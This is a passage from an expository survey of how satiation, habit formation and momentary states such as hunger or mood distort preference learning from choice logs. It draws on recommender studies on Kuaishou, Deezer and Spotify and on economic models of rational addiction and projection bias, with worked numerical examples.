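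The algorithm has a guaranteed limit on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with a planner that knows the true numbers. For K items and a long enough run of T steps, regret is at most a constant times √K × T^(2/3) × log T, if no window is longer than T^(2/3) steps. This limit grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. In simulations of 60 to 400 steps, regret grew at close to the predicted rate. However, the comparison planner starts each window with the satiation the learner has already caused, so the guarantee doesn't count how much the learner's choices in one window reduce rewards in later ones.

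The exploration would also be unpleasant for a listener. It takes about T^(2/3) of the T steps, which is 100 out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million. With five songs and 1,000 plays, the service would have to play each song about 20 times in a row. Leqi and colleagues discuss gentler schedules, such as rotating through the items during exploration, but their estimation method relies on evenly spaced plays. They also treat satiation with each item as independent, though they note that a diner sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid another. McAlister's stocks of attributes allow for that.

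### Repetition on Kuaishou

Much of the evidence from a working platform comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined a week of viewing by 7,176 users in August 2020, with 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. They measured satisfaction by the share of a video that a user watched and by the time the user spent in its comments section. Both measures were lower when the user had seen more videos with the same tag in the past hour, and when less time had passed since the last such video.

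The smallest group in the comparison by number of videos contained 31,277 views, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But watching a small share of each video can also cause a high count, because people who skip quickly get through more videos in an hour. The heavy viewers may also have been tired of the app as a whole.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, made a more telling comparison using data from tens of millions of Kuaishou users. They tracked the effective view-through rate, which measures how often users properly watch the videos they see. As the number of videos a user had recently watched from one category rose, the rate for further videos from that category fell markedly, dropping below the rate for videos from other categories shown at about the same point. Tiredness with the whole session would have affected both kinds of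 video.

Both groups built recommenders that use this effect. Gao and colleagues calculate a user's satisfaction with a video by dividing the user's fixed interest in it by 1 + e, where e measures recent exposure to similar videos. An interest of 3 yields a satisfaction of 2 when e is 0.5 and of 1 when e is 2. Each past video adds an amount to e that fades with time, and it fades faster the less that video has in common with the one being scored. As written, the formula sets the distance between identical videos to zero, so the contribution of an identical past video never fades.

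They trained a recommender against this model of the user and tested it in two simulated environments, where it collected more total satisfaction than the alternatives. The test favored this recommender, though, because the simulated users followed a "feel bored then quit" rule that the researchers had added.

Li and colleagues' model, FRec, compares each candidate video with the user's most recent ones and subtracts a predicted amount of fatigue from its score. Logs contain no label for fatigue, so the researchers made their own training examples by replacing some of the recent items in a user's history with copies of the candidate. They then trained the model to predict more fatigue for the altered history.

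The main offline measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't. Random ranking scores 0.5.

| Data | Best earlier model | FRec |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, public data | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| Taobao, a shopping platform | 0.853 | 0.880 |
| Kuaishou, industrial data | 0.730 | 0.741 |

The industrial data provide the most realistic test because the unchosen items were videos that Kuaishou had shown the user and the user had not clicked. In the public data, the unchosen items were random ones that the user may never have seen.

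Li and colleagues then tested FRec on millions of Kuaishou users for seven days against one of the best earlier models. Time in the app rose by 0.3%, the number of videos properly watched by 0.47%, and the number of categories watched by 0.41%. View-through also improved among users who had already watched many similar videos, as a model of satiation would predict. But the similarity of consecutive videos fell by only 0.14%, so part of the gain may have come from better ranking in general. A week is also too short to show whether users became more satisfied with the app.

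Another simulation had the opposite result. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports that users watch longer when videos come from similar categories and stop sooner when the content is more diverse. The simulation rearranged recorded sessions and used a trained model to predict how long users would have watched, so no real user saw the new order. The rearrangement also moved less popular videos toward the top, which could by itself reduce viewing. Longer viewing is also an ambiguous sign, since people can keep watching videos they enjoy less and less.

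### Too much novelty

A recommender can't deal with satiation simply by adding unfamiliar items. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for "exploration saturation", the point at which more novelty and diversity stop helping a user. This is not satiation as defined here, because it concerns too many unfamiliar items, and the study didn't measure recovery.

Ayiku and colleagues ran four standard recommenders on film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and listening records from 1,000 Last.fm users. They sorted the recommendation lists by diversity and checked how often each list contained the item the user later chose. On Last.fm, one recommender's hit rate fell steadily as its lists became more diverse, while another's rose at first and then leveled off. On MovieLens, hit rates varied less with diversity. Users with short histories reached saturation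 earlier, which the researchers interpret as a lower tolerance for exploration.

That interpretation is doubtful. The study places a user's saturation point at the first step where more diversity brings no increase in hits. If a recommender never correctly predicts a user's next item, the hit rate stays at zero and the user counts as saturated immediately. This is most likely to happen to users with short histories, because the recommender has little data on them. The study gives reason to doubt that one level of diversity suits everyone, but its historical data can't show how people would have reacted to lists they never saw.

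### Newer systems

Early fatigue models used simple counts. Li and colleagues describe one that fed the number of repeated items and categories into decision trees, and another that calculated fatigue from such counts with a hand-chosen quadratic formula. *Multi-granularity Fatigue in Recommendation* (2022) modeled fatigue at several levels, from coarse to fine. FRec replaced the counts with learned measures of similarity.

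*Interest Changes* (Cai, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company NetEase that turns a user's past activity into histograms and uses them to tell whether an interest is emerging, stable or declining. In an online test, the system raised the click rate by 0.38%, the conversion rate by 1.04% and time per user by 0.25%. But a declining interest may be gone for good, unlike a satiated one, which comes back.

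Other systems use far more history. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) describes a model for the video app Douyin that handles sequences of 10,000 past interactions. Generative recommenders, which produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word, are also replacing older designs. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compared them with older sequence models by repeatedly training each recommender on the reactions of simulated users. The range of categories narrowed in most tests, though generally less with generative recommenders.

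Companies also correct for repetition after the main model has ranked the items. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this using measures of how familiar a user already is with the content. Many services use fixed rules, such as a ban on two items from the same category in a row, but these easily miss repeats. *SR-Agent* (2026) gives the example of a shopping service that listed massage hammers, manual massagers and fitness massage tools in separate categories, so its rule didn't count them as repeats. The service also kept showing a user pants with unrelated products in between, and the rule never took effect because it compared only two items at a time. *SR-Agent* uses a simulated user and AI agents to find such failures and propose tighter limits, for example on how many pairs of pants a shopper sees in a session.

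### Can a long history replace a law of satiation?

A separate account of satiation might seem unnecessary for models that take thousands of past interactions as input. Under the rebounding-bandit law, satiation is a weighted sum of past plays plus noise. A play one step ago has weight γ, one two steps ago has weight γ², and so on. A neural network given the whole history can compute that sum, or learn a different decay curve if this one is wrong.

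In advertising data, the timing of past exposures helps predict clicks. In a comparison from *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue*, a model that ignored the time since a user's last ad predicted too many clicks from people who had just seen one. Advertisers commonly deal with this by giving their models the elapsed time or the number of past ads.

What a model can learn about recovery depends on the gaps between exposures in its data. Suppose a music service has always alternated two songs, and every play in its log earns 2.33. At least three explanations fit:

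| b | γ | λ | Alternating | Repeating one song | After a long rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | any | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.33 | −1 | 4 |

The first row has no satiation, while in the last row a song on constant repeat is worse than silence. A million more alternating plays would not help a model choose between these explanations, even if it could read the entire history.

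Real logs contain more varied gaps between repeats, but the recommender largely determines them. If it limits repeats, the logs rarely record what happens after a short gap, and if it drops a category once the user starts skipping, they rarely record the user's interest recovering. When users leave because they are bored, the logs also don't record what they would have enjoyed an hour later.

Li and colleagues found signs of this weakness in existing sequence models. For each test case from Taobao, they counted how often the unchosen item's category had appeared in the user's last three hours and subtracted the count for the chosen item's category. The two best earlier models did worse as this difference grew, especially once it reached five items, while FRec's accuracy held steady. The earlier models had apparently learned to predict that people would choose more of what they had just looked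 at. Because the unchosen items were random, the test doesn't show that users had grown tired of those items' categories.

Researchers sometimes fill the gap in the data with an assumption. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026), which describes a generative recommender for both ads and ordinary items, creates its training data with a simulator. After each ad, the simulated user becomes less likely to accept another, and the likelihood then recovers linearly at a rate the researchers set. A model trained on these data can learn only the recovery they assumed. To measure real recovery, a service could randomly vary the time between repeats for a small share of its users, although some would see repeats sooner than they would like.

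## Habit and acquired taste

Habit formation is a rise in demand for an option caused by past consumption of it. Someone who drinks coffee every morning for a month, for example, usually wants it the next morning too, whereas someone who plays one song over and over soon wants a break from it.

Satiation and habit have opposite effects. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, expect satiation to matter more over short intervals and habit over long ones. For example, a diner may want a different cuisine every night while getting used to more expensive restaurants over the years. A break makes a satiated listener keener on a song but weakens a habit.

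In a log of choices, satiation produces reversals that go back and forth, whereas a habit can produce one reversal that lasts for years, as when someone who avoided sushi starts eating it every week.

### A taste that two trials can create

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B. B is always worth 2. A is worth 1 + 2h, where h is the strength of the person's habit. Choosing A changes h to (h + 1)/2, and choosing B changes it to h/2. The person always picks whichever option is worth more at that moment.

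With no habit, A is worth 1, so the person picks B. That leaves h at zero, and the person picks B forever. But suppose B is sold out on the first two occasions:

| Occasion | Habit h | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A (B sold out) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | A (B sold out) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | A |
| 4 | 0.875 | 2.75 | A |

From then on the person picks A every time, and its value approaches 3. The two trials gave one unit less value than two Bs would have. By the fourth occasion the person has made up the difference, with a total of 8.25 from A compared with 8 from four Bs. But someone who considers only the present would never choose to try A.

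The two people here follow the same rule, and they would have swapped tastes if they had swapped histories. A learner that ignores history would attribute their choices to heterogeneity between people, with one person who always wants B and another who, after the shortage, always wants A.

If the log contains one person's thirty Bs followed by thirty As, a Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores, just as it did for the diner's pizzas and salads. Giving recent choices more weight would help here, but not after a B interrupts the run of As. If the person's h started at zero, it is always below 1, so a single B brings it below 0.5 and the person goes back to B for good. A learner that relied on recent choices would keep predicting A for a while.

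The same choices could come from a harmful habit. Suppose h also lowers the value of everything by 3h, as when a smoker feels worse all day. A is then worth 1 − h and B is worth 2 − 3h. The gap between them is still 2h − 1, so the person makes the same choices. But A's value now falls toward 0, while someone who had never tried A would still get 2 from B. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap, it gives the same choice probabilities whether a taste enriches someone's life or harms it.

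### Becker and Murphy's rational addict

The person in the example never looks ahead. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) ask whether someone who anticipates every consequence could still become addicted. They extend Stigler and Becker's idea of consumption capital, the stock that past consumption builds up, and apply it to work, television and religion as well as drugs.

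In its simplest form, the stock S follows this rule:

change in S = c − δS

Here c is current consumption of the addictive good and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. The person's utility at any moment depends on c, S and consumption of everything else. The person plans consumption over a lifetime to maximize total utility, giving less weight to later years and staying within a lifetime budget.

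For a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption lowers both utility and earnings. The full price of a cigarette is therefore its shop price plus the money value of the later harm. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more of it later.

A larger stock pushes consumption in two directions. It can make another cigarette more desirable, which economists describe as a higher marginal utility. But it also raises the full price, because each addition to a large stock does more damage than the same addition to a small one. Consumption grows with the stock only if the first effect is stronger, a condition called adjacent complementarity. When utility and earnings are quadratic functions, the condition is:

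(σ + 2δ) × α_cs > −α_ss

α_cs measures how much a larger stock raises the benefit of consuming one more unit, −α_ss measures how quickly the damage accelerates, and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. Suppose α_cs is 1, −α_ss is 0.8 and δ is 0.3. If σ is 0.1, the left side is 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the condition fails. If σ is 0.3, the left side is 0.9, so the condition holds and the person is potentially addicted. People who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

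Whether such a person becomes addicted depends on their starting stock. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the person's best plan is to consume 0.6S − 0.2, or nothing if that is negative. At a stock of 2, the person consumes 1, which exactly replaces what fades, but this steady state is unstable. At a stock of 3, the person consumes 1.6 while 1.5 fades, so the stock and consumption both keep growing. At a stock of 1, the person consumes 0.4 while 0.5 fades, so they gradually stop consuming.

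If complementarity weakens as the stock gets larger, consumption can level off at a second, higher steady state that is stable. People then end up either there or near zero, and few consistently consume a little. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples of this split. They think alcohol consumption is spread more evenly because many people don't become addicted to it.

The theory also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly ("cold turkey") and that temporary stress can start a lasting addiction. Either would appear in a preference learner's data as a sudden, unexplained change of taste.

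Becker and Murphy call addicts rational in a weak sense, which requires a consistent plan but allows a person to discount the future very heavily. Someone who ignores the future entirely is potentially addicted whenever past consumption raises the marginal utility of present consumption. This describes the person choosing between A and B, whose tipping point is at h = 0.5. A learner therefore needs to account for the stock of past consumption whether or not people plan ahead.

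### Habit and satiation together

Many goods cause both satiation and habit. Baucells and Sarin give each good two state variables. The habituation level r is the amount of consumption the person is used to, and y is the current level of satiation. If the person consumes x in a period, then:

enjoyment = v(y + x − r) − v(y)

next r = αx + (1 − α)r

next y = γ(y + x − r)

The parameter α sets how fast the person gets used to a new level, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over. In the numerical examples, v of a positive amount is its square root, and v of a negative amount is −2.25 times the square root of its absolute value, so a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases.

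Someone who is used to one cup of coffee a day and is not satiated has r = 1 and y = 0. The daily cup gives an enjoyment of v(0) − v(0) = 0, but skipping it gives −2.25, so this person will choose coffee every time without enjoying it.

The same thing happens gradually to a beginner. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, a person who starts from zero and consumes one unit every period goes through these changes:

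| Period | Enjoyment | Advantage of consuming over skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.81 |

At first, satiation outweighs habit, so the advantage of consuming falls. Later, habit outweighs satiation, and the person wants the good more while enjoying it less. Choices depend on the right-hand column, so a learner that treats frequent choice as a sign of pleasure would infer that the person likes the good more and more.

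A person who goes without something they are used to develops negative satiation, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. If γ is 0.5, the coffee drinker who skips a day starts the next day with y = −0.5. Craving can make the next experience more enjoyable. For someone with r = 0, one unit gives enjoyment of 1 when y is 0 but 2.25 when y is −1.

A person could create a craving on purpose. Suppose α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, and someone with 100 units to consume wants the most enjoyment possible in a single period. Saving all 100 units for the last period gives enjoyment of 10. The best plan is to consume 26 units, then nothing for four periods, then the other 74, which gives a peak of 12. Consuming some early raises the level the person is used to, and the wait turns satiation into craving. According to Baucells and Sarin, promotions such as a short stay in a luxury resort work this way.

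In another of their examples, a person picks A or B in each of ten periods. A is the more valuable good, while B causes neither habit nor satiation. The sequence with the highest total enjoyment depends on which effects A has:

| Effects of A | Best sequence |
|---|---|
| Habit only | A A A A A A A A A A |
| Satiation only | A B A B A B A B A A |
| Both | A B A B A B A A A A |

When A has both effects, early breaks raise the total by letting satiation wear off, as they did with the favorite song. But as the habit grows, the person misses A more, and the enjoyment from a period with B falls from 0.29 to 0.25 and then 0.19. After the sixth period, breaks no longer raise the total.

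A person who takes the better option each time never chooses B, and gets a total of 3.91, compared with the planner's 4.16. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the planner's seven As and three Bs gives a score gap of only ln(7/3), or about 0.85. By this measure, the planner would look like a noisier and less enthusiastic version of the person who always takes A. But the two have identical tastes, and the planner does better because of the reversals.

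Habit can also create lasting differences between people who start out the same. Baucells and Sarin consider three equally good options with γ = 0.2. If α is 0.01 or less, the best plan rotates through all three. At 0.05 it alternates between two and leaves out the third, and at 0.1 or more it uses only one. Because the options are equally good, a chance event, such as a friend's invitation to play tennis, can determine which ones a person keeps. Brand loyalty may develop in the same way, although it can also reflect tastes that differed from the start.

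### Do real purchases fit a habit model?

*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) works out which purchases would rule out a habit model, without assuming a particular formula for utility. Such a test is useful because a theory that can explain rising, falling and alternating consumption might fit any pattern of purchases.

In the simplest version, a household's utility in one quarter depends on what it buys that quarter and how much tobacco it bought the quarter before. A household that plans ahead buys tobacco up to the point where its price equals the value of smoking now plus the value of the effect on the next quarter. If a pack costs 4 and the later harm is worth −3, smoking it now must be worth 7. Nobody observes these two values, so a computer searches for values and a discount rate that fit all of the household's purchases with one stable utility function. If none exist, the household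 fails the test.

In a model without habits, a household that plans its spending over time shouldn't buy more tobacco when tobacco's discounted price rises and nothing else changes. A habit model can allow this if the household smoked more in the previous quarter. Because the habit model permits more patterns of purchases, more households are bound to fit it.

Crawford tested 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using surveys from 1985 to 1997 that followed each household for up to eight quarters. To see how demanding each test was, he also ran it on randomly generated purchases:

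| Model | Households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning between quarters | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Planning, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

The last column is a measure of predictive success proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten. Adding a one-quarter tobacco habit lets about five times as many households pass, but random purchases pass just as often, so the improvement comes entirely from a looser test. The two-quarter habit does better than chance, though its 91% pass rate is also mostly due to how little the test rules out.

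Some households may also fail for reasons unrelated to habits, such as facing prices or interest rates that differed from the national ones used in the survey. Crawford adjusted the prices assumed for each failing household by the smallest amount that would let it pass the one-quarter test. For about half of them, this was equivalent to changing the interest rate by roughly half a percentage point or less.

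Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, tested Becker and Murphy's stock model on data from the same survey. They used 671 households that had bought tobacco in all eight quarters. In the stock model, every past purchase can affect the present, but only through a single quantity that fades at a constant rate. The one-quarter habit is the special case in which the stock fades completely by the next quarter. These are the results when households can borrow freely:

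| Model | Households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter habit | 25.9% | 22.6% | 3.3 |
| Two-quarter habit | 94.0% | 95.7% | −1.7 |
| Stock of past smoking | 52.6% | 37.6% | 15.0 |

The stock model has a much lower pass rate than the two-quarter habit, but it is the only one of the three that does far better on real purchases than on random ones. If households face limits on borrowing, its pass rate rises to 86.9%, but its advantage over chance falls to 8 points. The researchers had to guess each household's initial stock from its first two quarters of smoking, and they tried several values. They applied the same procedure to random purchases, so this flexibility alone doesn't explain the model's advantage.

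The two-quarter habit model was the most successful in Crawford's sample and the least successful in this one, so its success may depend on which households are sampled. The stock model's 15 points are better evidence that smokers' purchases depend on their past smoking. But comparison with random shoppers is a weak test, because almost any theory of orderly behavior should pass it.

Other things that persist over time can also look like habit. Demuynck and Verriest describe earlier work showing that standard tests of rational addiction, applied to national totals that change slowly from year to year, can make milk look more addictive than cigarettes. Household data avoid part of this problem, but Crawford notes that adding up purchases over a period also smooths them, which can look like habit.

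Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, models habits for ingredients rather than products, so a person who switches cereals can still have a habit for sugar. The study covers 2,282 households in two American towns in 2010 and 2011 and describes each cereal by 23 characteristics. When the model allows no habits, 52.37% of the households pass. Allowing habits for sugar and sodium raises this to 54.69%, or 53 more households.

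Auer stresses that all 53 households switched in the same direction, from failing to passing, and reports a tiny p-value. But the model with habits includes the one without them as a special case, so no household could have switched the other way. Changing which characteristics can form habits also makes almost no difference to the pass rate, which is 54.60% with sugar alone, 54.65% with sodium alone and 54.69% with all 23 characteristics. Most failures arise because cereal prices don't match the values of the listed characteristics, which has nothing to do with habits.

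Among the households whose prices did fit, allowing for habits also made the remaining inconsistencies smaller. But slightly altered versions of the data came almost as close to consistency as the real purchases, so the test of behavior wasn't demanding. The test also lets past sugar consumption either raise or lower the value of more sugar, so a household that passes only when past consumption is allowed to matter could be showing satiation rather than habit. The cereal data give little evidence of habit, and the evidence for a stock of past consumption comes mainly from tobacco.

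### Repeated exposure on platforms

Listening logs record individual plays, so they can show tastes changing in more detail than quarterly purchases can. Simply encountering something repeatedly makes people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Liking eventually peaks and declines, forming an upside-down U.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, looked for this curve on the music service Deezer. They chose songs released in August 2022, because few people would already know them, and followed them until December. They grouped listener-song pairs by the total number of exposures, from 5 to 50, and counted a song as listened to if the person played more than 80% of it.

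The share was about 62% at the first exposure in all four groups. It rose and then fell in the three groups with 17 or more exposures, but fell from the start in the group with 5 to 16. Listeners also left longer gaps between plays toward the end, as would be expected from satiation. The same team had earlier found that for classic rock, which many listeners already know, the chance of listening falls steadily with exposure.

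The equal starting points suggest that the heavy listeners didn't like their songs more from the beginning. But the researchers grouped people by how often they eventually encountered a song, so anyone whose interest grew for another reason, such as hearing friends praise the song, would tend to end up in a group with more exposures. The curves fit the mere exposure effect, but they don't prove that repetition caused the initial rise.

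A recommender can model the effect by representing a person's taste and each item as points in the same space. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) formalizes both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, the tendency of enjoyment to drift back toward a baseline. In its model of mere exposure, as Sguerra and colleagues describe it, each encounter with an item moves the person's point toward that item. A recommender that keeps showing someone what they already like then strengthens that liking and makes its own predictions come true.

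Sguerra and colleagues object to the model because getting to know the Rolling Stones needn't make anyone like the Beatles less. Suppose a listener's taste is (1, 0), where the first number is their liking for the Beatles and the second their liking for the Stones. If one Stones song moves that point a tenth of the way to (0, 1), the new taste is (0.9, 0.1), so their liking for the Beatles has fallen. In the model, more exposure to a band also always increases liking for it, with no peak after which liking declines.

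The Ex2Vec model changes only the distance between the listener and the song just played. Each play shortens that distance by an amount that fades with time, and interest is greatest at a medium distance. For illustration, suppose interest is 4d − d², where d is the distance. A challenging song that starts at a distance of 3 has an interest of 3. Plays that bring it to 2 raise interest to 4, and further plays that bring it to 1 lower interest to 3 again. An easier song that starts at 2 can only become less interesting with repetition.

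One quantity thus produces both an acquired taste and satiation, so a break can either raise or lower interest. For an overplayed song at a distance of 1, a short break raises interest, but a long enough break returns the distance to 3 and the acquired taste disappears. The model cannot represent a taste that lasts without further listening.

Sguerra and colleagues tested whether Ex2Vec could predict if a person would listen to a song at each exposure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for plays and skips, on which guessing scores 50%. Ex2Vec scored 64.3%, compared with 59.9% for predicting that people would do the same as last time. Three other models scored about 58%. The test didn't include a version of Ex2Vec without the peak, so it isn't clear how much the peak contributed to the gain.

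Watching short videos may become a habit, which could explain why users watched similar videos for longer in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* while satisfaction fell on Kuaishou. But a long session alone doesn't establish addiction in Becker and Murphy's sense, which requires that watching more now makes the person watch more later. A platform could test this by randomly varying what users see one day and recording how long they watch in the following days.

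## Hunger, mood and time of day

Satiation and habit come from consuming the option itself. Momentary states such as hunger, tiredness, pain, mood and the time of day don't depend on the option, and most of them pass within minutes or hours. For example, a listener may want a fast song at the gym but not in bed, even if they have never heard it before. Hunger does depend on past eating, but it affects a much wider range of options than satiation does, since someone who skipped lunch will find almost any food more appealing.

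### What a mood can change

Suppose an office worker usually buys an apple from the vending machine at two o'clock and a chocolate bar at five. By five, the worker may not have eaten for hours and may need energy for a long ride home, in which case hunger has changed what is good for them. Or their mood after a bad meeting may make them crave chocolate, changing what they want but not what is good for them. Or they may still want the apple but be so tired that they misjudge and press the wrong button.

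The machine's log is the same in all three cases, and a model that takes the hour as an input would predict the chocolate purchases equally well in each. But an owner who stocks more chocolate for the late afternoon would be meeting a need in the first case, feeding a craving in the second and profiting from a mistake in the third.

### Visceral states

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, uses the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, physical pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings. They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how much a person wants particular things. Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors from tastes, which people store in memory and change slowly through experience and reflection. A change of taste alters someone's behavior permanently, whereas visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances, such as the time since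 the last meal.

People handle mild visceral states fairly well. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early. Stronger states make people act against their own interests, and at the extreme people don't decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Loewenstein describes this as a gap between an option's actual value, which is implied by the person's behavior, and its desired value, which reflects what the person sees as their own interest. The gap widens as the state intensifies. A program that fits scores to choices estimates the actual value, so its estimates are least reliable as a guide to people's interests when they are very hungry, angry or afraid.

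These effects are also selective. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to become impatient about food but no more impatient than usual about money. A learner therefore couldn't correct for hunger by adjusting all of a person's choices in the same way.

One of Loewenstein's examples comes from a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most of them changed their minds after labor began, and none did so earlier. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decisions. Loewenstein describes the women as relatively cavalier about their future pain. On that reading, the earlier choice was the poorer guide, because pain makes anesthesia more valuable. But the reversal is also compatible with the view that pain overrode a considered wish.

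### Projection bias

People often have to choose in one state for another, as when they order dinner before they are hungry. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose that people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. Their formula is:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

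If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly. If α is 1, the person assumes that the future will feel exactly like the present.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 4 to someone who is full, while an apple is worth 6 in both cases. A hungry person orders a snack to eat right after lunch next week. The apple would be the better choice, but if α is 0.5, the predicted value of the chocolate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and the person orders it. Any α above one third leads to the same mistake.

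The model also changes what can be inferred from a purchase. Suppose a tent costs $110 and will give 100 days of use, worth $1 a day on average. On a sunny day, camping feels worth $1.50 a day. With an α of 0.4, a shopper values each future day at $1.20 and the tent at $120, and buys it. On a gray day, when camping feels worth 50 cents a day, the same shopper values the tent at $80 and doesn't buy it. With only one chance to buy, shoppers are as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But people usually get many chances, and returning a tent is harder than buying one, so Loewenstein and colleagues expect people to buy too many durable goods on average. A recommender trained on the sales log would estimate that the tent was worth at least $110 to this shopper, when it was worth $100.

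The formula uses the same α for every state, so it can't describe someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. Its inventors consider the single α too restrictive for a general definition.

### Snacks for next week

The clearest evidence on hunger comes from Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998). They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack (a chocolate bar, crisps or coated nuts). They chose a week ahead, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice.

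Each row of the table describes 50 people. The last column follows from the reported shares who changed their minds.

| When choosing ahead | When eating | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Chose unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

When choosing in advance, people took their future hunger into account. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78% ordered an unhealthy snack if they would be hungry when they ate it, compared with 42% if they would be full. That difference may be sensible, since a filling snack is more useful to a hungry person. But present hunger also mattered. Among people who would be full when they ate, 42% of those who chose while hungry ordered an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who chose while full. The hungry choosers resemble the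 office worker who, when hungry, changed the next day's lunch order to pizza.

These shares give a rough estimate of α. The Bradley–Terry model converts the share of people choosing the unhealthy snack into a gap between its score and the fruit's. The gap is 1.27 for people who were hungry both times and −1.05 for people who were full both times. For people who were hungry when they chose and would be full when they ate, it is −0.32. That is 31% of the way from the correct value of −1.05 toward the value for hungry people, so α is about 0.31. The same calculation for full people choosing for a hungry moment gives 0.44. With 50 people in a group, the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance. The calculation also treats 50 people with different tastes as if they were one person.

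The researchers didn't measure hunger directly. They used time of day as a proxy, but people differ between lunchtime and late afternoon in other ways, such as how tired they are.

The change from people's advance choices to their choices on the day was larger than any effect of hunger. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If each person's two choices were independent draws from the same fixed scores, switches in the two directions would be about equally common.

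Hunger can't explain most of these switches, because people who were equally hungry or equally full on both occasions also made them. Read and van Leeuwen attribute them to the extra weight people give the present. Suppose fruit gives 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, a chocolate bar gives 100 and 100, and people count anything that isn't immediate at half its value. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future and count at half, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. Rabin (2011), in *Healthy Habits*, treats this extra weight on the present as a separate error from projection bias, since a person can predict their tastes perfectly and still give in to it. A grocery service that pools orders for next week with orders for delivery in twenty minutes would mix two systematically different sets of choices,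 even if it knew exactly how hungry each customer was.

### Music by the hour

Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, analyzed more than two billion plays on Spotify. They averaged features such as loudness, tempo and danceability for each of the 168 hours of the week, then used a program to group the hours with the most similar music. The program found five groups, each covering a continuous stretch of the day: morning, afternoon, evening, night, and late night to early morning. These came in the same order every day.

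The night block usually began at 11 p.m., but on Friday and Saturday nights it began at 3 or 4 a.m. because the evening's danceable music went on longer. This suggests that what people are doing matters at least as much as the time. A recommender that used the hour but not the day of the week would choose the wrong music for midnight on Saturday.

These data don't identify individual listeners, so the rhythm could come from different kinds of people listening at different hours. Earlier research on a million Spotify users, which Heggli and colleagues cite, makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. It compared each person's listening with their own average and found that people played more energetic music during working hours and more relaxing music late at night. Age, sex and region affected how energetic people's music was overall, but the daily pattern was similar across these groups.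 Music was also generally most energetic around midsummer.

The average differences are tiny, however. Mean tempo stayed between 122.3 and 122.8 beats per minute in all five blocks, a difference too small to hear. People listen to a wide variety of music at every hour, and the blocks probably differ mainly in how often unusual songs appear, such as very slow ones at night.

### How much the state helps a prediction

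Context-aware recommenders use the hour, the place or the user's activity as an extra input. Mood-aware ones also use mood, which users report or the system infers from their recent behavior. The gain in accuracy depends on whether the context or mood changes which option is the best guess.

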